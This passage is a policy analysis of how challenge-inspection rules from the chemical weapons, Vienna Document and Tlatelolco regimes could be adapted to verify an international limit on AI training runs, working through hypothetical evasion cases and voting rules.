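The convention's staffing rules would also help both sides. Part X, as reprinted on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, bars nationals of A and B from the inspection team, so B would have less reason to fear that A was using the inspection to steal secrets. A could send an observer, who may stay in contact with A's embassy. B could turn the observer away, but the inspectors would have to report the refusal. Refusing to admit the inspectors would be strong evidence against B, since managed access would have let it protect its data. B might do better to let them in and cover the servers, as the convention allows.

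Under the Vienna Document, A could ask to inspect the area around the building without mentioning the building itself, and four officers could be in the country within 36 hours. They could fly over the area, but B could call the building a sensitive point and keep them out. They might see lorries leaving, but would otherwise learn little that A's photographs had not shown. Closing the building would prove nothing, because the rules allow it. Turning away the whole team would be more revealing if B normally accepted visits and had not yet filled its quota.

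An automatic trigger, as in the Uppsala proposal, would need no request, but it might not be set off by all of A's evidence. A's satellite photographs would count only if A submitted them and the system accepted them. If B first had five days to explain itself, it could delete the records of the run in that time.

The probability that a site was hiding a training run after a refusal would depend on the evidence that had triggered the inspection request. In the earlier screening example, that probability was 3.5% for a site with one suspicious sign and 39% for a site with two independent signs. Suppose a cheating state refuses inspectors nine times in ten and an innocent state one time in ten. A refusal would then raise the probability to about 25% after one sign and 85% after two. Punishing every refusal alike would therefore be a mistake, and A's photographs and shipping records would be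 far more useful together than either would be alone.

### If the building belongs to a lawful cloud provider

Suppose instead that a cloud company owns the building and rents its chips to thousands of customers. B did register the site, but under the company's head office address, and no run at the site has come near the limit. A has the same evidence as before.

A question would settle this more easily than an inspection, so the 1992 Tlatelolco rules would work well here, though they are very weak against a cheat. B could send the register entry and the company's lease, and A could compare them with its photographs. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require B to acknowledge such a question within 36 hours.

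Under the 1967 rules, A could request an inspection without questioning B first, and A would normally pay for it. B could also request an inspection of itself, and the report to all members would clear the company. The inspectors would only need to count the chips and compare the total with the register, so they would have no reason to examine customers' data. Under the chemical convention, the Council would review whether A had abused its right, but A had two good signs and an address missing from the register.

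The automatic trigger would be the most troublesome model for this company. A growing cloud business keeps buying chips and using more power, so it could set off the trigger repeatedly until somebody corrected the register.

### If B has moved the chips

Now suppose the inspectors find a building with 28 MW of power and cooling, and rows of empty racks. Under the 1967 text they could trace the chips, because they have a right of access to every place and all information directly connected with the suspicion. That should include a second building and the haulage company's records. A chemical inspection covers the site inside an agreed perimeter, so A would have to make a new request for the second building, and B would get at least another 12 hours' notice.

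Scher and colleagues would make the move itself a violation. Their draft requires 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, even within one country, and approval from the agreement's technical body. Broken chips count as working until that body certifies their destruction, so B could not explain the empty racks by saying it had scrapped the servers. It would have to produce 20,000 chips or admit that it could not. This works only if A's shipping records convincingly show that the chips were there.

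B could also disperse the chips permanently. In this example, twenty sites with 1,000 chips each would not have to register unless the agreement counted linked sites as one. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a similar gap in the organisation's own draft treaty, even though its threshold was only 16 H100-equivalents. The draft banned training across linked clusters, but a cheat could still have hidden thousands of chips in clusters too small to register. If inspectors found one, the owner could have denied that it was part of anything larger.

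MIRI's remedy was to limit an unregistered cluster's memory as well as its computing power. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and requires five times as many clusters. These estimates are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried. But they suggest that the network would need tens of thousands of clusters, with technicians visiting each one, any of whom might reveal the secret training.

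Inspecting one cluster could expose the others if its network traffic led to them, although MIRI accepts that a careful operator could disguise the traffic. MIRI also lists random inspections by the United States and China as a way to find such a network of clusters, but the draft's inspection clause does not clearly provide for them because it requires "credible information" about a suspected site.

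### If B is a great power or has one as its protector

If B had joined only through a side protocol, as Britain did with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, A might have no right to inspect it. Tlatelolco forbids reservations, so its full members cannot opt out of individual articles. An AI agreement could copy that rule and require the great powers to join as full members, though some might then refuse to join.

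With B as a full member, how easily a protector can block the inspection depends on the voting rule. It would need 31 of the Council's 41 votes under the chemical convention, and three of five under the 1992 Tlatelolco rules. MIRI's draft would let the United States or China block an inspection of itself or its allies with a single vote. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published six months later, keeps that rule.

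However, no voting rule can force a great power to admit inspectors. If B refused, any proposal for UN sanctions would go to the Security Council, where B or its protector might hold a veto. A's most credible response might be to stop observing the training limit. If A is also a major AI power, B would then lose much of what it gained from the agreement. A small country could not make that threat and would depend on the states that supply B with chips to put pressure on B.

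B could also leave the agreement, as North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Tlatelolco requires three months' notice. B's current run would pass the limit within those three months, while B still had to obey the rules. But if B gave notice and began a new 145-day run the same day, the limit would stop applying with nearly two months of training left, and B could finish the run lawfully. An AI agreement would need a notice period longer than the runs it is meant to prevent.

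### What the cases share and where they differ

Requests carried most weight where the suspected state already had a duty to declare something. North Korea had declared its plutonium, so inspectors could show that the declaration was wrong. Britain had no duty to declare what its warships carried in 1982, so it could decline to answer. Likewise, if B had no duty to register its data centre, A's photographs would show only that B had a large one. The chemical convention depends more on purpose, since a tank of undeclared chlorine may be legal. Scher and colleagues avoid arguments about purpose by treating unauthorised AI development that breaks their draft's training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its owner intended.

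The treaties require very different amounts of evidence. The Vienna Document has required none since 1994, while a government using the chemical convention must supply all appropriate information behind its suspicion. Persuading other governments may matter more than meeting the formal test. In North Korea's case, the IAEA's own samples supported the American satellite images. An AI inspectorate that tracked chip sales could provide similar support. If its records showed 20,000 chips that B could not account for, other governments would have independent evidence to consider alongside A's photographs.

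A voting rule that makes inspections hard to block helps a government that has decided to request one, but does not make it more likely to ask. No government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though one goes ahead unless a large majority stops it. The Vienna Document also lets requests go ahead without a vote, but governments have used it for decades.

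Much of the difference lies in the consequences of making a request. A Vienna request takes two days of a few officers' time and involves no accusation. The IAEA's request to North Korea led within 31 days to a notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the invented case, A's shipping records might have come from an informant whom B could identify. B might also respond by asking to inspect A's data centres, and A would worry about its companies' secrets even if it had broken no rule. An automatic trigger would remove the accusation, but A would still have to decide whether to share its intelligence.

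The cases differ most in how long the evidence lasts. Inspectors who arrived late could still find uranium particles at Dair Alzour, but they would have missed the depth charges that the British navy moved from ship to ship. B's chips would take longer to move than the depth charges, but the logs of its run could disappear within hours. Inspectors would then arrive too late under any of these models, and could be too late even if they came within the 24 hours in MIRI's draft.

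Reducing five days to one would therefore do little to preserve proof of the run. To preserve the chips, somebody has to start watching the exits early, which matters more than when the inspectors get inside. For AI, the most valuable change to the chemical convention's rules would be to end the period of up to 24 hours in which B need not record what leaves.

### What carries over from the 1967 right

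| Part of the 1967 right | Does it carry over to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any party can request an inspection | Yes | The state with the best evidence may have no seat on the Council |
| The right covers violations about to happen | Yes | A run passes the limit only after weeks or months of computation |
| An accused party can request its own inspection | Yes | A lawful owner can clear its name without waiting for an accuser |
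| The right covers acts abroad on a party's behalf | Yes, if the host country is a member | States can rent chips in other countries |
| Access extends to every place connected with the suspicion | Yes | Chips can change buildings |
| The Council cannot refuse a request | With a change | A large majority should be able to stop a malicious one |
| The Council acts "immediately" | With a change | The text needs deadlines in hours, inspectors on call and an early watch on the exits |
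| Inspectors have full and free access | With a change | They need it to count chips, but not to read models or customers' data |
| The requesting party normally pays | With a change | The cost could deter a poor state with good evidence |
| The UN and every party receive the whole report | With a change | Technical details could help rivals |
| An inspection can settle whether a party broke the ban | No, for past training runs | Computation leaves no lasting trace in the building |
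| The answer to a refusal is a recommendation or a report to the UN | No | The United States and China both have vetoes in the Security Council |

Argentina and Brazil joined Tlatelolco only after its members had given up the right to an inspection that no committee could refuse. Yet both belong to the chemical convention, which has nearly the same right and whose 193 parties also include China and the United States. The parties may have accepted it because three-quarters of the Council can stop an abusive request and managed access protects their secrets. Tlatelolco's 1967 text offered neither protection. Negotiators of an AI agreement should therefore try adding both before they let a committee block inspections.

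A less encouraging explanation is that governments accept the chemical convention's inspection right because they expect never to be inspected under it. Frequent inspections would test this. If members began to leave or turn inspectors away, even the revised form of the 1967 right would be too strong for an AI agreement.

The accused party's right to request an inspection needs a safeguard, because B could move its chips, invite the inspectors and then cite the empty hall as proof of innocence. An inspection requested by B should therefore not prevent A from requesting another, and the inspectors should report only what was in the building that day.

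Limits on access should depend on what the inspectors are trying to find out. B should have to let them open the servers for a chip count, but could reasonably insist that a trusted computer examine any records of past runs. The report could follow the chemical convention, under which every party receives the findings and the detailed information goes into an appendix that stays with the inspectorate.

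The members of an AI agreement could share the cost of inspections and charge the requesting party only if its request was abusive. Counting chips takes a few technicians a few days, so the expense would be small.

The ability to prove that somebody has broken the main ban is the hardest part to replace. An inspector who finds 20,000 unregistered chips has found only a lesser violation, and may never learn what the chips were for. The penalty for hiding a large site would therefore have to be severe enough on its own to deter secret training. It would also have to apply to a state that kept inspectors out, since B would otherwise do better to refuse them than to let them count the chips.
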